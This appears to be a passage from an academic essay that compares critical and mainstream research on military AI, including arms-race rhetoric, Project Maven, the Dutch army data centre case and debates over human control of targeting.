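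Engineers can reduce such errors with better data, but critical scholars argue that a system could be equally accurate for everyone and still operate only over some people's homes. They also ask where armed forces try out new weapons. Bode and Huelss cite media reports that Azerbaijan used the Israeli Harop, which can search for a target and crash into it, in a deadly attack on a bus in April 2016. In *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), the journalist Antony Loewenstein argues that Israeli companies sell weapons and surveillance tools as proven because Israel has used them on Palestinians.

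Ukraine does not fit the account of powerful states experimenting on weaker ones, because in 2025 its state defence-technology agency began inviting foreign companies to test their products in the war. Ukraine's elected government can weigh the risks to its own people against the danger of losing, while villagers in Yemen had no say over American drones. But the Ukrainian government cannot consent for people on the Russian side of the front, some of whom are Ukrainian civilians under occupation.

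### Firms and talk of an arms race

Governments usually justify military AI by pointing to their rivals. Critical work on political economy examines who benefits from this explanation. Talk of an arms race helps companies sell expensive software and gives officials a reason to move quickly and spend heavily. The purchases then alarm other governments, which buy more themselves, and their purchases seem to confirm that there was a race all along.

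In his 2017 memorandum establishing Project Maven, Robert Work cited "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Suchman reads this as part of rhetoric that makes an AI arms race seem inescapable. Palantir, the main developer of the Maven Smart System, later won a $480 million army contract. Work later helped lead a national commission on AI with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has since founded a drone company.

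Such connections show interests, but they do not show that those interests caused the policy, since companies lobby for many products that armed forces never buy. Talk of a race can be influential and wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Such warnings can also be accurate even if an American company profits from making them, as with the warning that Russia's drones are killing Ukrainians.

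The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon doesn't fit well with a theory in which companies drive adoption, because the government pushed for fewer limits than its supplier wanted. OpenAI's agreement, announced hours after the government punished Anthropic, fits the theory better, since one company's refusal achieves little when another will sell. Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, cites an article in which five academics, including Bode and Schwarz, argue that companies cannot be the last check on unreasonable government demands, a view most mainstream analysts would share.

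A Dutch case suggests that ambition inside the armed forces can also drive adoption, even without pressure from a foreign rival. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an army data centre called the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre unlawfully tracked Dutch citizens and tried to predict their mood and behaviour. It stopped only after the newspaper NRC exposed it. According to IRW, a Utrecht research programme on remote warfare, a freedom-of-information request then led to the release of more than 400 military orders, minutes and emails. Lauren Gould and three colleagues studied these documents and found that an entrepreneurial attitude, informal arrangements and an emphasis on experimentation held the centre together and helped to deflect criticism.

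Researchers could use the timing of purchases to separate two possible causes of adoption, threats from rivals and the influence of companies. If threats drive adoption, orders should rise after new intelligence about a rival's systems. If companies drive it, orders should follow lobbying and the movement of officials into industry, even when the intelligence hasn't changed. Much of the intelligence is classified, so historians may be able to answer this question for older programmes decades before anyone can answer it for current ones.

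### Two sets of notes on one strike

The truck outside the farmhouse would produce different notes depending on who studied the attack.

| Part of the case | A mainstream researcher records | A critical researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 0.92 | How many trucks with this score turn out to be enemy vehicles | Who labelled the training images and what they treated as signs of an enemy |
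| The four minutes | Whether officers with ten minutes catch more errors | When four minutes became usual and who could have objected |
| The approval | Whether the officer had the information and authority to refuse | What happens to officers who refuse often |
| The two dead men | Whether they were fighters and whether the attack was lawful | How the army classified them and what their neighbours say about them |
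| The software | Its cost and error rate compared with the alternatives | Who proposed it, who profits and which threat they cited |
| The wider conflict | Whether the attack weakened or provoked the enemy | Whether people near the farm feel safer |

The experimenter and the critical researcher would each need some of the other's findings. An experiment might find that officers catch no more errors in ten minutes than in four. Without interviews, the experimenter might conclude that time does not matter and miss that the officers had been checking the truck against the same mistaken idea of what an enemy truck looks like. The critical researcher might show that the label rested on a guess about armed men, but she would have to count cases to learn whether such guesses are wrong 3 per cent of the time or 30.

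### How critical researchers work

Critical scholars mostly use interpretive methods, which aim to establish how people understand what they are doing. In an interview, a researcher might ask an officer to describe the last target she rejected, which is harder to answer with official phrases than a general question about human control. During fieldwork, the researcher watches people work and notes what they do but don't talk about. This is how Cohn learned which remarks strategists ignored.

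Researchers who analyse texts collect statements over a period and look for what the speakers take for granted and when this changes. In the Geneva talks, for example, they could compare how successive drafts describe the human role. Varella records that the United States proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in March 2026 in place of human control. Researchers who study practices reconstruct routines from manuals, accident reports and training records, much as Bode and Watts did for the Patriot.

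Critical research depends on access, which armed forces seldom give their critics. It also depends on the researcher's judgement, since another reader might find a different assumption in the same document. Researchers can reduce this problem by publishing their documents, having a second person read them independently and looking for cases that contradict their interpretation. The Dutch documents are valuable partly because other scholars can check them.

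### Objections and answers

Many mainstream scholars complain that critical claims are hard to test. If a state accepts weaker human control, a critical scholar can say that practice has changed the norm, and if the state resists, that the norm is contested. Interpretive scholars often answer that they aim to understand what actions mean, not to predict them. This is a fair defence of Cohn's study, but it is less convincing for Bode and Huelss, who make a causal claim when they say that practice changes what states regard as appropriate. Critics can reasonably ask what evidence would count against that claim.

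Events since 2018 partly support Bode and Huelss. Autonomous weapons have spread, and British officials have considered relaxing their own rules, but a large majority of states has also voted for negotiations on an instrument. Procedural and public norms seem to be moving apart, as Bode and Huelss expected, but it is less clear that the norms set by practice are prevailing over the public ones.

The objection that this research gives policymakers little guidance applies to some authors more than others. Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* ends by calling for money to go to diplomacy and social justice instead of faster warfare, which does not help a defence minister decide what to do about a targeting system already in use. Other critical scholars are more specific. Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* advised the British Parliament that the government should align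 its definition of autonomous weapons with its allies' and acknowledge that systems with autonomous functions are already in wide use. Bode led a project from June 2024 to December 2025 on practices that sustain and strengthen human control, and the Center for War Studies (2026) published a report from it in January. Military readers also take an interest. A review from Air University Press, the US Air Force's academic publisher, called Bode and Huelss's 2022 book a "novel contribution".

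Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how a system selects targets, know the situation, and can question the machine's decision. These conditions are sensible for the officer with the truck, but applied strictly to a ship's defences, they would rule out a gun that has six seconds to fire, and the crew might die as a result. An article in War on the Rocks argues that in such cases a human in the loop can make a system perform worse, and that an illusion of control can distract from better safeguards. Bode and Watts would need either an exception for missile defence or an argument that the crew should accept the risk.

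The neglect of deterrence is a more serious weakness. Much critical work examines how armies imagine threats, but less of it deals with rivals who do attack. In her essay on military "precision", Suchman accepts that armed forces have valid reasons to exist, but she does not discuss how a state should deter an invasion while demilitarising. Critical scholars can reply that deterrence also endangers people, and that those who assess threats often have an interest in finding them. Both points are true, but states still need a way to deter attacks such as Russia's advance on Kyiv in February 2022.

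Critical scholars could use their own methods to study this problem. Finland has left the ban on anti-personnel mines, and people near its border with Russia may have to live with both mines and the threat of invasion. Interviews could show whether they feel safer, what they would give up for protection, and whether they would trust a drone that chooses its own targets to patrol near their homes.
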